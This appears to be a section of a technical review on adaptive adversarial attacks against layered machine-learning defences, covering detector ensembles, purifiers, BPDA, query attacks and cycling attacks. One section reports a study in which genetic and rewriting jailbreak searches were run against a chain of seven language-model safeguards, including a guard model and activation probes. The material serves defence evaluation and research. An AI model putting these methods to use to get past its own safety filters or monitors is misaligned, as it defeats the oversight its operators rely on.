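To attack the three detectors together, He and colleagues used the extra rejection class that Carlini and Wagner had devised for single detectors. They set the detector score D to the highest of the three detectors' scores, so D was negative only when all three accepted the image.

Images made to fool one detector fooled the others at very different rates. Images tuned against a detector by Gong and colleagues fooled one by Feinman and colleagues 96% of the time, but images tuned against Feinman's detector fooled Gong's only 21% of the time and one by Metzen and colleagues 18% of the time. An attack aimed at all three still needed an average change of only 0.18, too small to see, although the 18% rate alone might have suggested that Feinman's and Metzen's detectors would together stop most attacks. Transfer between detectors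 helps to explain why the combination was weak, but a low transfer rate doesn't show that a combination is strong.

Combining the defences did increase the change an attacker had to make to an image, by 81% for the specialists and about 60% for the three detectors. If the largest change allowed had been between 0.11 and 0.18, the detectors would probably have stopped some attacks. He et al. nevertheless concluded that combining weak defences was not enough to make a strong one, because the altered images still looked much like the originals.

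Their result covers three combinations, and *ATHENA* (2020) is more optimistic about larger ones. It reports that two or three image transformations are rarely effective against every attack, but that many diverse ones can compensate for each other's weaknesses. However, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, AutoAttack succeeded against a later ensemble defence on at most 52% of attempts, while an adaptive attack succeeded on more than 85%.

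### Seven safeguards around a language model

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities on a chain of safeguards for language models. The attacker's aim was to make the model comply with a harmful request, and each case was one of 100 such requests. There was no perturbation budget, since the attacker could reword the request or add text to it. The seven safeguards were:

- a filter that rejects improbable text;
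- a statistic that flags unusual tokens, the word fragments a language model reads;
- a guard model, which is a separate language model trained to recognise harmful prompts and answers;
- two probes, simple classifiers that read the main model's internal activity at an early and a middle layer;
- a system prompt that encourages refusal;
- an aggregator that runs the model on several randomly altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority.

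Alotaibi and Ahmed tested two attacks against two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat, running each attack three times with different random seeds. The first was a genetic search that recombined stock sentences placed before the request, trying about 720 candidates per case. The second used a language model to rewrite the prompt and tried about 24 candidates per case. Both attacks took account of the safeguard they faced.

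They also ran each attack repeatedly with no safeguard in place. On Vicuna, two runs of the genetic search tended to succeed on the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.620. The failures of two safeguards would have to correlate more strongly than this baseline before the overlap could be attributed to the safeguards. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, the correlation ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. The highest value was only 0.026 above the average baseline and fell within the range of the three baseline estimates, 0.564 to 0.658.

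The safeguards weren't independent, but much of their correlation arose because some requests were easier to get past the model than others. Once Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model, the average correlation among those 15 pairs fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. It fell by only 34% on Llama-2, where the attack rarely succeeded.

Pairs that included the guard model had correlations of 0.11 or less. The guard blocked nearly every attack from the genetic search, which left few failures to compare. These low values are therefore weak evidence that the guard complements the other safeguards.

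In the test on shared inputs, the text filter and the early-layer probe both failed to block any of 800 attack prompts, so their failures had a correlation of 1. Their failures also had a correlation of 1 with those of the undefended model. Without that comparison, a tester might have concluded that the two safeguards shared a specific weakness, when neither was stopping any attacks.

To measure the residual, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked assembled chains directly. They compared the results with an estimate from the separate attacks, which counted a request as lost only if every safeguard in the chain had failed on it. These are the results on Vicuna, where the undefended model failed on 74% of requests:

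| Chain | Estimate from separate attacks | Measured on the chain | Strongest safeguard alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Text filter and token statistic | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token statistic and aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |

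The estimated failure rate was too low for every chain except the full one, where the guard model left too few successful attacks for a useful comparison. On Llama-2, the chain of six failed on 6.3% of requests, while the estimate was 1.3%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, but chance in the search could explain much of it. With a success rate of 74% and a correlation of 0.62, the formula predicts that two runs against the undefended model would both succeed on about 67% of requests. Treating the two runs as separate stages would therefore show an apparent gain of 7 percentage points with no defence present, and the gaps for the four pairs are 7 to 9 points. In an estimate built from separate attacks, failures due to chance are counted as protection, and with six safeguards there are more opportunities for such failures.

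The evidence that the safeguards interact is clearer on harmless prompts, where no search was involved. The full chain of seven safeguards refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, 23 more than the 60 that at least one safeguard refused when run alone. Two of the safeguards change how the model generates its answer, so the others were not running under the conditions in which they had been tested.

The miss rate also depended on the attack. The guard model let through 3% of attacks from the genetic search but 19% from the language model that rewrote prompts, even though the language model tried about a thirtieth as many candidates. Miss rates from different attacks therefore can't be combined into an estimate for a chain.

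These figures may not carry over to current systems. Both target models date from 2023 and are small by today's standards, and the study covered only single prompts from one set of 100 requests. Correlations are also hardest to estimate when safeguards work well, because there are few failures to compare.

### What layering still buys

Correlation reduces the benefit of a second stage but does not necessarily remove it. On a fixed set of inputs, the second stage helps whenever it catches something the first misses. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, systems that took a majority vote among three programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some of these systems did worse than some single programs. The chain of six safeguards on Vicuna also improved on its strongest member, failing on 57% of requests instead of 65%, but none of the four pairs improved on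 its stronger member.

The best second stage is one that is strong where the first is weak, which may not be the one with the lowest miss rate. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, make this point about systems for detecting intruders on a network, and recommend measuring each detector separately on each type of attack. Suppose that there are two equally common types of attack and three detectors, and that within each type the detectors fail independently:

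| | Misses on type 1 | Misses on type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 2% | 50% | 26% |
| Detector B | 50% | 2% | 26% |
| Detector C | 2% | 50% | 26% |
| A and B together | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| A and C together | 0.04% | 25% | 12.5% |

Multiplying the average miss rates gives 6.8% for both pairs. A and B together miss 1% of attacks, whichever type the attacker uses, but an attacker who uses only type 2 gets past A and C 25% of the time. The 1% figure assumes that the attacker doesn't search within a type for inputs that both detectors miss, so even a well-chosen pair needs to be tested with an attack aimed at both detectors at once.

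A second detector can also add false alarms. If two detectors each flag 5% of clean images and neither changes what the other receives, together they flag between 5% and 10%. The total is lowest when they flag the same images. Detectors that catch different attacks may also flag different clean images, which raises the total.

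## What happens when an attack cannot see what a stage does?

To attack a whole chain with PGD, an attacker needs to know how a small change to the original input affects the loss at the end. The gradient provides this information only if every stage has a usable derivative. Researchers call the absence of a useful gradient gradient masking. The obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues found in 2018 are one kind of gradient masking.

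### How one stage blocks the gradient

Take a purifier p followed by a classifier, and let u = p(x) be the purified image. The chain rule gives

∇ₓL = J(x)ᵀ ∇ᵤL.

Here ∇ᵤL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the purified image. J(x), the Jacobian, is a table of derivatives showing how each purified value responds to each original value. Each further stage adds another Jacobian to the product. Software computes the product from the output back towards the input, so one bad factor spoils the gradient for every earlier stage and for the input.

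As in the defences from 2018, rounding makes a stage's Jacobian zero almost everywhere, which makes the whole chain-rule product zero, and randomness changes the Jacobian on every run. A purifier that applies a large network hundreds of times may have a usable Jacobian that takes too much memory to compute.

Suppose a purifier rounds each input value to the nearest multiple of 0.3 before passing it to the earlier two-input classifier, whose score is s = 2x₁ − x₂. The original input (0.50, 0.85) becomes (0.6, 0.9), which scores 0.3 and gets the correct label A. A slight change to either value doesn't change the rounded result, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. But lowering x₁ below 0.45, well within the budget of 0.10, makes it round to 0.3, so the score drops to −0.3 and the label changes to B.

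The attacker could ignore the purifier and attack the classifier alone. The point (0.46, 0.94) fools the bare classifier, with a score of −0.02, but the purifier rounds it to (0.6, 0.9) and the classifier answers A again. An attack tuned on the classifier alone doesn't measure how the purifier alters the change, so nothing steers the search towards changes that survive.

### A stand-in on the backward pass

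Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, repairs a stage that has no useful derivative:

1. Run the input through the real defence, including the awkward stage, and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient back to that stage's output in the ordinary way.
3. Carry the gradient through the stage using the derivative of a smooth stand-in g, chosen so that g(x) ≈ p(x).
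4. Continue back to the input and take a PGD step.

A purifier's output is supposed to resemble its input, so attackers often replace the purifier with the identity, g(x) = x, when computing gradients. The gradient at the purified image then passes to the original image unchanged.

In the rounding example, the loss −s has the gradient (−2, +1) at the purified point, and BPDA applies it directly to the input. With a step size of 0.04, the first step reaches (0.46, 0.89), which still rounds to (0.6, 0.9). The second reaches (0.42, 0.93), which rounds to (0.3, 0.9) and gets the answer B. The stand-in only has to give a roughly correct direction, because the attack is still tested against the real stage.

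### Averaging over randomness

For random stages, attackers use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many draws of the random choices:

∇ₓ E[L(x, r)] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓL(x, rᵢ),

where r₁ to rₙ are independent draws. The attacker repeats the averaging at every PGD step.

Averaging matters because PGD uses only the sign of each slope. Suppose the true slope for one pixel is 1, but the defence's randomness makes measurements of it vary in a bell curve around 1 with a standard deviation of 5. A single measurement has the right sign about 58% of the time. The average of 40 measurements has a standard deviation of 5/√40, or about 0.79, so it has the right sign about 90% of the time.

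An attack can sometimes use a few well-chosen values instead of random draws. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a speech-recognition defence that transcribes a whole recording and also an opening portion of it, then rejects the recording if the transcripts disagree. The portion's length varies at random from 20% to 80% of the recording. They searched for recordings that passed at all of 25%, 50% and 75%, and found that these also passed at lengths in between. With no limit on how much the attack could change a recording, every attempt succeeded. The median change was 46 on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for an undefended recogniser.

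### ME-Net

ME-Net needs both repairs, because it discards pixels at random and then reconstructs the image by a method with no convenient derivative.

Tramèr and colleagues first reproduced the developers' attack, which used BPDA with the identity function as the stand-in and left the standard version of ME-Net with 35% accuracy. When they averaged the BPDA gradient over 40 random choices of pixels at each step, accuracy fell to 15%. The defence, budget and stand-in were unchanged, so at least 20 of the original 35 percentage points were due to noise in the attacker's gradient.

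The identity was also an inaccurate stand-in. It is accurate only if the reconstruction resembles the original image, but on CIFAR-10 the reconstruction was nearly the same as the image with the pixels missing. Discarding pixels has an exact derivative, so Tramèr and colleagues tried using it and keeping BPDA only for the reconstruction. This did slightly worse than using BPDA for both steps, which shows that a stand-in that is more accurate in theory doesn't always give a better search direction.

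Next they removed the cleaning step and attacked ME-Net's classifier by itself. They could not reduce its accuracy below 10%, although its developers had trained it only on masked and reconstructed images, without adversarial training. Much of the 15% accuracy that remained after the attack on the full defence may therefore come from the classifier, and the cleaning step may add little at test time.

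ME-Net's developers had tried another adaptive attack, which found a perturbation for the reconstructed image and then added it to the original. This attack did much worse than BPDA because its search did not account for the cleaning step, which the perturbation still had to go through.

### Differentiating the whole purifier

The identity function is a poor approximation of a diffusion purifier, because the purifier can substantially alter even a clean image. The exact derivative exists, but ordinary software computes it by keeping the intermediate results of every purification step in memory. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found that this exhausted their graphics card's memory after 150 steps of a purifier that runs for 1,500.

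Their solution, gradient checkpointing, spends extra computing time to save memory:

1. Run the purifier forwards. At each step, save only the current image and the random noise, and discard the network's internal results.
2. Return to the last saved image, repeat that single step with the same noise, and compute its derivative.
3. Multiply the derivative into the gradient, free the memory and move back one step.

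Reusing the saved noise is essential because fresh noise would give the derivative of a different run. Graphics memory use stays constant however long the purifier runs, but the computation takes about twice as long.

Du and colleagues compared this attack with BPDA on 510 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255. Both attacks averaged over 20 random draws at each step.

| Purifier | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under full gradient |
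|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 93.3% | 86.1% | 41.8% |
| A diffusion model with discrete steps | 90.8% | 76.5% | 35.5% |
| Energy-based model | 84.5% | 49.8% | 6.1% |

DiffPure's 41.8% is also below the roughly 46% from earlier re-evaluations. The gap was smaller under the ℓ2 norm with a budget of 0.5, where DiffPure kept 89.8% under BPDA and 77.7% under the full gradient.

The last row of the table needs a qualification. An energy-based model assigns each image a number U, its energy, which is low for realistic images. The purifier repeatedly moves the image towards lower energy and adds noise z:

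xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (η²/2)∇U(xₖ) + ηzₖ.

The derivative of this step is I − (η²/2)∇²U(xₖ), where I is the identity matrix and ∇²U contains the second derivatives of the energy. The original purifier's network was built from piecewise linear units, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Each step's derivative is then I, and so is the product of all 1,500. The exact gradient is therefore the same as the one BPDA gives with the identity, so computing it gives the attacker no advantage.

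Du and colleagues therefore retrained the energy model with smooth units, and the 6.1% applies to this new version. The original kept 53.5% when they re-evaluated it. The original may be more robust, or it may only be harder to differentiate through. An attacker could test this by using the original purifier on the forward pass and the smooth version on the backward pass.

When a purifier is random, testers must also decide what counts as a successful attack. Suppose an altered image fools the defence on one run in 20. If a tester checks it at each of 100 attack steps and counts any error as success, the attack will almost certainly be recorded as successful (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%). Du and colleagues instead purified each finished image 50 times and averaged the classifier's scores. When they re-tested an earlier attack on DiffPure this way, they measured 61.6% accuracy, where the attack's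 developers had reported 46.9%. Averaging is the right test for a system that purifies many times before answering, though 50 purifications take 50 times as much computation as one. An image that works one time in 20 is still a real threat to a system that purifies once and lets attackers retry.

Computing full gradients is slow, which is one reason testers still use the identity. Each experiment on DiffPure took Du and colleagues nine days. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) describes a defence for systems that detect synthetic speech. The defence first purifies a recording lightly. If this changes the detector's score by more than a threshold, it purifies the recording strongly before the final decision.

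This threshold test flagged at least 90% of recordings altered to fool the detector alone. When the attack covered the whole chain, the test flagged only about a third. The equal error rate, at which the detector misses fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech, rose from about 4% to 25% with one detector and to 13% with another.

For this test, Kayhan and Yan used BPDA with the identity, 20 PGD steps and eight random draws per step. One light and one strong purification together take about 48 seconds, so attacking a single recording could take over two hours if the runs are sequential. Kayhan and Yan warn that more steps or draws may weaken the defence further, and Du and colleagues' results suggest that a better derivative would also weaken it.

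### Attacking through a different purifier

An attacker who can't differentiate the deployed purifier, or doesn't know which one it is, can craft adversarial examples against a substitute purifier and submit those. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested this on eight purifiers, from blurring and JPEG compression to DiffPure and newer diffusion methods. As the substitute, they used a small diffusion purifier with three denoising steps. The attacker knew the classifier, which had no adversarial training, but never queried the target purifiers. The perturbation budget was 4/255.

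Several of the attacks they compared differ mainly in how much feedback they take from the stand-in:

| Attack | Average success, eight purifiers | Success against DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the classifier alone | 16% | 6% |
| Through the stand-in, with the identity as its derivative and averaging over randomness | 48% | 16% |
| Through the stand-in, with its real derivative but no averaging | 66% | 49% |
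| Through the stand-in, with its real derivative and averaging | 79% | 64% |

For comparison, the purifiers by themselves caused errors on about 7% of unaltered images. The 80.4% average that Wang and colleagues highlight for the last attack also includes the classifier with no purifier.

Keeping a purifier secret gives little protection if the attacker has a suitable stand-in, but the choice of stand-in matters a great deal. Attacks built with a blurring filter as the stand-in succeeded every time against that filter but only 7% of the time against DiffPure. Wang and colleagues explain that a weak purifier leaves many parts of the image open to manipulation, so the attack relies on changes that a stronger purifier removes.

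But examples made through a purifier don't always work elsewhere. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) protected a system that checks whether two recordings come from the same person. Their purifiers add noise that a network has learned to shape. They also tested plain random noise and AudioPure, an audio version of DiffPure. The table gives equal error rates, so a higher number means a more successful attack.

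| Purifier | Attack on the verifier alone, purifier in place | Attack through the purifier, purifier in place | The recordings from the previous column, purifier removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 3.8% | 41.6% | 2.4% |
| Learned noise, simply added (PnP-Gaussian) | 6.7% | 53.3% | 1.2% |
| Learned noise, mixed in as in a diffusion model (PnP-Diff) | 4.5% | 11.2% | 14.6% |
| AudioPure | 3.9% | 10.4% | 8.6% |

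An attack on one configuration of a defence is poor evidence about another. With no purifier, the attack on the verifier alone produced an error rate of 69.4%, but every purifier stopped most of that attack. Attacks made through plain noise or PnP-Gaussian were far more effective, but the recordings they produced had almost no effect once the purifier was removed. The 1.2% error rate in the table is no higher than the verifier's 1.25% on unaltered recordings. Recordings made through PnP-Diff, however, caused more errors without it. The image attacks also worked without a purifier, and Wang and colleagues' examples fooled the undefended classifier 88% of the time.

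The AudioPure result may partly reflect gradient masking. At the settings Bai and colleagues used, AudioPure and plain noise distorted the recordings by almost the same amount and did equally well when the attack targeted only the verifier. When the attack went through the purifier too, plain noise did four times worse than AudioPure. Adding noise has an exact derivative, the identity, but AudioPure also runs a denoising network, which may provide real protection or may only make the gradient harder to follow. An attack that averages over random draws would help to separate these explanations. Bai and colleagues' main text describes an attack through the whole pipeline but does not describe such averaging.

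### Queries and misleading scores

Queries avoid the need for derivatives. If a system returns scores, an attacker can choose a random direction v, query the system on either side of the input, and estimate the slope along v as

[L(x + σv) − L(x − σv)] / 2σ.

Repeating this for many directions gives an estimate of the gradient. Every stage affects the final score, so the estimate accounts for all of them. If a stage rounds its input, σ must be large enough to move that input from one rounding level to the next.

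Estimating gradients from a defence's outputs takes many queries. Measuring each value of a CIFAR-10 image separately takes 6,144 queries for one gradient, although random directions can work with fewer. Randomness in the defence raises the number further. If a nudge changes the score by 0.001 and the defence's noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the attacker needs about 5,000 queries on each side before the noise in the difference is as small as the effect. ME-Net's resistance to two query-based attacks in its developers' tests is therefore weak evidence that it is robust.

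Some defences deliberately make the scores misleading. Many query attacks track the margin, which is the correct label's score minus the highest other score. They try a small change, keep it if the margin falls, and succeed once the margin is negative. An earlier defence made the reported margin rise over short ranges when the true margin fell, so progress looked like a setback. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) describes an attack that beat this defence by switching between lowering and raising the reported margin whenever it stalled. On one ImageNet model, the attack cut accuracy from 79.9% to 17.5%.

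Their own defence is meant to mislead searches in both directions. It divides the margin into intervals of length τ. If an interval starts at b and the true margin is b + r, the system reports one of two values:

high: b + hτ + (1 − h)r

low: b + hτ − hr

Narrow alternating bands of r determine which formula applies. Fu and colleagues set τ = 6 and h = 0.3. An attack might then meet these candidates in turn:

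| True margin | Formula | Reported margin | Attacker's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.86 | high | 5.20 | starting point |
| 4.74 | low | 0.38 | keep |
| 4.00 | low | 0.60 | reject |
| 1.00 | high | 2.50 | reject |

After the second candidate, almost every better candidate in the same interval looks worse, so the search gets stuck. Fu and colleagues prove that, if each change moves the margin only slightly, an attack that accepts only apparent improvements has an exponentially small chance of success, even with unlimited queries. The proof covers a version of the defence that chooses between the formulas at random, and it applies only to attacks that follow this rule.

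Fu and colleagues also ran the adaptive test of their defence themselves. They used one attack, Square Attack, with four rules for accepting a candidate and a limit of 2,500 queries per image. These are the accuracies for one of their three ImageNet models:

| Rule | No defence | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only improvements | 1.6% | 72.3% |
| Reverse direction when stuck | 5.9% | 71.9% |
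| Sometimes accept a worse candidate | 36.4% | 64.8% |
| Accept worse candidates less and less often | 58.1% | 60.9% |

The last rule hurt the defence most, reducing its accuracy to 60.9%, but it is a weak attack, since even the undefended model keeps 58.1% accuracy against it. The 60.9% is therefore poor evidence that the defence is robust.

An attacker can use the published formulas to build a stronger attack. Within an interval, the low values never exceed b + hτ and the high values never fall below it, so the attacker can tell from the reported number which formula produced it and solve for the true margin. A reported 0.60 is below 1.8, so the true margin is (1.8 − 0.60)/0.3 = 4.00. A reported 2.50 is above 1.8, so the true margin is (2.50 − 1.8)/0.7 = 1.00. This also works for the random version. None of the four rules uses this calculation. An attacker who uses it and knows τ and h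 should do as well as against the undefended model, where Square Attack left 1.6%. Keeping τ and h secret would help only if attackers couldn't estimate them from their queries.

The defence never changes the predicted label, so it has no effect on attacks that use only labels.

### When only the final verdict is visible

The attacker may receive even less than a label and learn only whether an input got past every stage. A simple calculation shows how much harder this can make the attack. Suppose an input has two parts, and each of two stages judges one of them. For each part, 1 candidate in 1,000 passes, independently of the other part.

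An attacker that sees each stage's verdict needs 1,000 tries on average to find a first part that passes. It then keeps that part and varies the second, which takes another 1,000 tries, for a total of 2,000. If the attacker sees only the joint verdict, both parts must be right in the same try. The chance of that is 1 in 1,000 × 1,000, so the search takes a million tries on average. With three such stages, the averages are 3,000 tries and a billion.

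Against a two-stage defence, the attacker needs only the first stage's verdict in addition to the final one. If an input passes the first stage, the attacker can tell from the final verdict whether it also passes the second.

The saving depends on being able to vary one part without disturbing the other. In an image, the same pixels usually affect every stage. Suppose that each change aimed at the second stage also undoes the pass at the first with probability q. The attacker can discard those changes and return to the saved candidate, but only a share 1 − q of the tries are then useful. If the two effects are independent, the total is about

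1,000 + 1,000/(1 − q).

This gives 2,000 tries when q is 0, 11,000 when it is 0.9, and about a million when it is 0.999, where the separate verdicts no longer help. Conflict between stages can therefore greatly increase the number of tries an attack needs, even when the attacker sees everything.

A system also reveals its detector's verdicts if it answers "rejected" for some inputs and gives a label for others. Even if the system hides the verdict, a user may be able to infer it from the response time. With one of the detectors Kayhan and Yan tested, their defence takes about 6 seconds when it doesn't flag a recording and 48 when it does.

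An attacker with a good copy of the system can read every verdict from the copy, and Wang and colleagues' results show that a copy of the purifier need not be exact. Hiding verdicts mainly makes more work for attackers who can't build a copy, but it also makes more work for testers. In the million-try example, a test that stops after 10,000 tries has only a 1% chance of finding an input that beats the chain.

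## How does an attack cycle between stages without undoing its own progress?

The usual way to get one input past both a classifier and a detector is to add a loss for each and run PGD on the sum. A cycling attack instead works on one stage at a time and switches between stages during the search.

### One loss with a weight

In a targeted attack, the usual method minimises

L(x′, t) + λg(x′)

within the perturbation budget. L is the classifier's loss for the target label t, g is the detector's score, and the weight λ sets how much the detector counts. Metzen and colleagues used a combined loss of this kind in 2017. In the same year, Carlini and Wagner described constructing the loss as the hardest step in attacking a detector. The method is still common. For example, *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one network to another, tests them with four attacks that each combine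 a classifier term and a detector term.

Early attacks on undefended classifiers also needed a weight, λ. They looked for the smallest change that caused an error by minimising the size of the change plus λ times the classifier's loss. PGD removed the weight by fixing a budget for the size of the change and optimising only the loss, since clipping is enough to enforce the budget. Bryniarski and colleagues point out that a detector brings the weight back, because the input must now meet two conditions that depend on complicated functions, and clipping can't enforce either.

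Nobody knows the right λ in advance. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) searched by hand and found that 8 worked against one detector, while 5 was too small and 10 too large. The detector's developers had tried the same form of loss without success, and Carlini couldn't explain why.

Some tests don't tune the weight. The adaptive attack in *USAD* (2026) subtracts the detector's statistic from the classifier's loss, which amounts to a weight of 1. It sums the classifier's loss over a batch of images but computes one statistic for the whole batch, so the balance between the two may depend on the batch size. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence whose original adaptive test added four terms and put a weight on only one. They suspected that the classifier's term would dominate the others.

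The right λ can also change during the search. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss often has a length of 0.00001 or less when the classifier is confident, but it can be as large as 1 when the top two labels are almost tied. If the detector's gradient has a length of 0.01 throughout and λ is 1, the detector's term is 1,000 times stronger than the classifier's at the start and 100 times weaker near the classifier's decision boundary. A loss based on the margin between class scores varies much less, usually by no more than a factor of ten, so λ is easier to set, though still needed.

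In some cases no fixed λ works. Suppose that an attacker can change two input values by δ₁ and δ₂, each by at most 1 in either direction. The classifier gives a wrong answer when δ₁ is at least 0.5. The detector computes the score

D = 0.8δ₁ − 0.6δ₂

and accepts the input when D is at most 0.1. Many permitted changes beat both stages, including (0.6, 0.8), where D is 0. A weighted attack that minimises −δ₁ + λD ends at one of three points:

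| Weight | End point | Classifier | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1.25 | (1, 1) | wrong | rejects (D = 0.2) |
| Exactly 1.25 | (0, 1) | correct | accepts (D = −0.6) |
| Above 1.25 | (−1, 1) | correct | accepts (D = −1.4) |

The weighted sum of the losses keeps improving after one condition is met, so the attack moves to the edge of the budget and misses the solutions in between. Losses on real networks are curved, though, so a suitable λ may exist, as one did for Carlini.

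Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis*, attacked their own detector on CIFAR-10 with several values of a weight σ. At 0 the attack ignores the detector, and at 1 it ignores the classifier. They used 20 PGD steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255. They had already trained the detector for five rounds on attacks aimed at it.

| σ | Attacks that fooled the classifier | Attacks the detector caught |
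|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.3% | 98.1% |
| 0.2 | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| 0.4 | 61.2% | 98.7% |
| 0.6 | 55.6% | 98.5% |
| 0.8 | 48.0% | 98.2% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 93.0% |

Raising σ from 0 to 0.8 halved the share of images that fooled the classifier, but it didn't make the attack any harder to detect. The sweep alone doesn't show whether the detector is robust to these attacks or 20 steps are too few to get past it.

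### Perturbation waste

Bryniarski and colleagues call the underlying fault perturbation waste. Write the two conditions for success as c₁(x′) ≤ 0 and c₂(x′) ≤ 0. An input has perturbation waste if, for some margin m,

c₁(x′) < −m < 0 and c₂(x′) > 0,

or the same with c₁ and c₂ exchanged. In words, the input beats one stage by more than it needs to and still fails against the other.

In the example, c₁ is 0.5 − δ₁ and c₂ is D − 0.1. At (1, 1), c₁ is −0.5 and c₂ is 0.1. The attack has gone twice as far as it needs to fool the classifier, and the extra distance triggers the detector. Reducing δ₁ to 0.8 lowers D to 0.04, so the input then evades both stages.

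A weight λ that is too small tends to waste budget on the classifier, and one that is too large tends to waste it on the detector. An attacker who already had a successful input could in principle work out the range of weights that would have led to it, but would no longer need one. Bryniarski and colleagues add that the weight must suit both the start and the end of the search, and that in the worst case no single value does.

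An attack that wastes part of its budget wouldn't necessarily succeed by using it better, because it can beat one stage by a wide margin even when no permitted input beats both. The size of m also can't be compared directly across stages, because a classifier's scores and a detector's may be on different scales.

### Switching between stages

The simplest cycling attack is fixed alternation:

1. On odd-numbered steps, follow the gradient that makes the classifier's answer worse.
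2. On even-numbered steps, follow the gradient that lowers the detector's score.
3. After every step, project the input back into the budget and test it against both stages.

Wang and colleagues used this scheme alongside their weighted attack. The scheme needs no λ, but it takes detector steps even when the detector already accepts the input.

Selective gradient descent chooses each step according to the classifier's current answer:

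1. Run the classifier on the current input.
2. If it doesn't give the target label, take a step that lowers the classifier's loss for that label.
3. If it does, take a step that lowers the detector's score.
4. Project the input back into the budget, test it against both stages and repeat.

Carlini used this switch in an untargeted attack in 2020, and Bryniarski and colleagues developed it into a general method the following year. *GeoDetect* (2026) still uses selective descent as one of its adaptive tests.

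In the two-value example with steps of length 0.2, fixed alternation succeeds at step 17, at (0.52, 0.96), and selective descent at step 14, at (0.64, 0.72). From step 6 onwards, every detector step in fixed alternation starts from an input the detector already accepts, and the attack ends with D at −0.16, well below the required 0.1.

Taking separate steps also stops a large gradient from masking a small one, if the attacker scales every step to a set length. Without scaling, a classifier gradient of 0.00001 would barely move the input, and the attack would stall.

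Selective descent never takes a step against the classifier while the classifier is already fooled, but a single large step can still overshoot. Bryniarski and colleagues write that the method completely eliminates perturbation waste, which is true only of waste from steps taken after the classifier is fooled.

An attack can also switch too early. If it stops attacking the classifier as soon as the label changes, the next detector step may change the label back. Tramèr and colleagues therefore kept attacking the classifier until the target label's score exceeded every other label's by a small margin κ before switching to the detector. In the two-value example, a detector step of length 0.1 lowers δ₁ by 0.08, so continuing until δ₁ reaches 0.6 instead of 0.5 leaves enough margin for one such step.

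Tramèr and colleagues also preferred targeted attacks when switching between stages. The defence they attacked had a separate detector for each class and used only the one for the predicted class. The developers' own attack fooled the classifier and then raised the scores of the detectors for all the wrong classes, so it used some of its budget on detectors that didn't affect the result. With a target class fixed from the start, the attack can concentrate on that class's detector. If it instead followed the current prediction, the prediction could flip to another wrong class and make the earlier work useless. Tramèr and colleagues tried each wrong class in turn with 100 PGD steps and kept the best result, which takes 900 steps per image on CIFAR-10.

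### Why steps cancel

Let g₁ be the direction that most quickly improves the attack against the classifier, and g₂ the direction that most quickly improves it against the detector. A step of size η along g₁ changes the attack's position against the detector by about

η(g₁ · g₂).

The dot product g₁ · g₂ is positive when the two directions broadly agree, and a step against the classifier then also helps against the detector. When it is negative, the directions conflict, and as the attack alternates between classifier and detector steps, each step undoes some of the progress made against the other stage.

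In the example, g₁ is (1, 0) and g₂ is (−0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, and their dot product is −0.8. A classifier step of length 0.5 therefore raises D by 0.4, and a detector step of the same length lowers δ₁ by 0.4. The table shows an attack that starts at (0, 0) and takes steps of this length. The classifier's answer changes after every step, so fixed alternation and selective descent take the same path. The shortfall is the larger of 0.5 − δ₁ and D − 0.1, and the attack succeeds when the shortfall reaches zero.

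| Step | Stage attacked | Position | Classifier | Detector | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | (0, 0) | correct | accepts (0) | 0.5 |
| 1 | classifier | (0.5, 0) | wrong | rejects (0.4) | 0.3 |
| 2 | detector | (0.1, 0.3) | correct | accepts (−0.1) | 0.4 |
| 3 | classifier | (0.6, 0.3) | wrong | rejects (0.3) | 0.2 |
| 4 | detector | (0.2, 0.6) | correct | accepts (−0.2) | 0.3 |
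| 5 | classifier | (0.7, 0.6) | wrong | rejects (0.2) | 0.1 |
| 6 | detector | (0.3, 0.9) | correct | accepts (−0.3) | 0.2 |
| 7 | classifier | (0.8, 0.9) | wrong | accepts (0.1) | 0 |

Each pair of steps covers a total distance of 1 but moves the input by only (0.1, 0.3) overall. The attack succeeds at step 7, but a tester who stopped at step 6 would report that the defence held, because none of the first six inputs gets past both stages.

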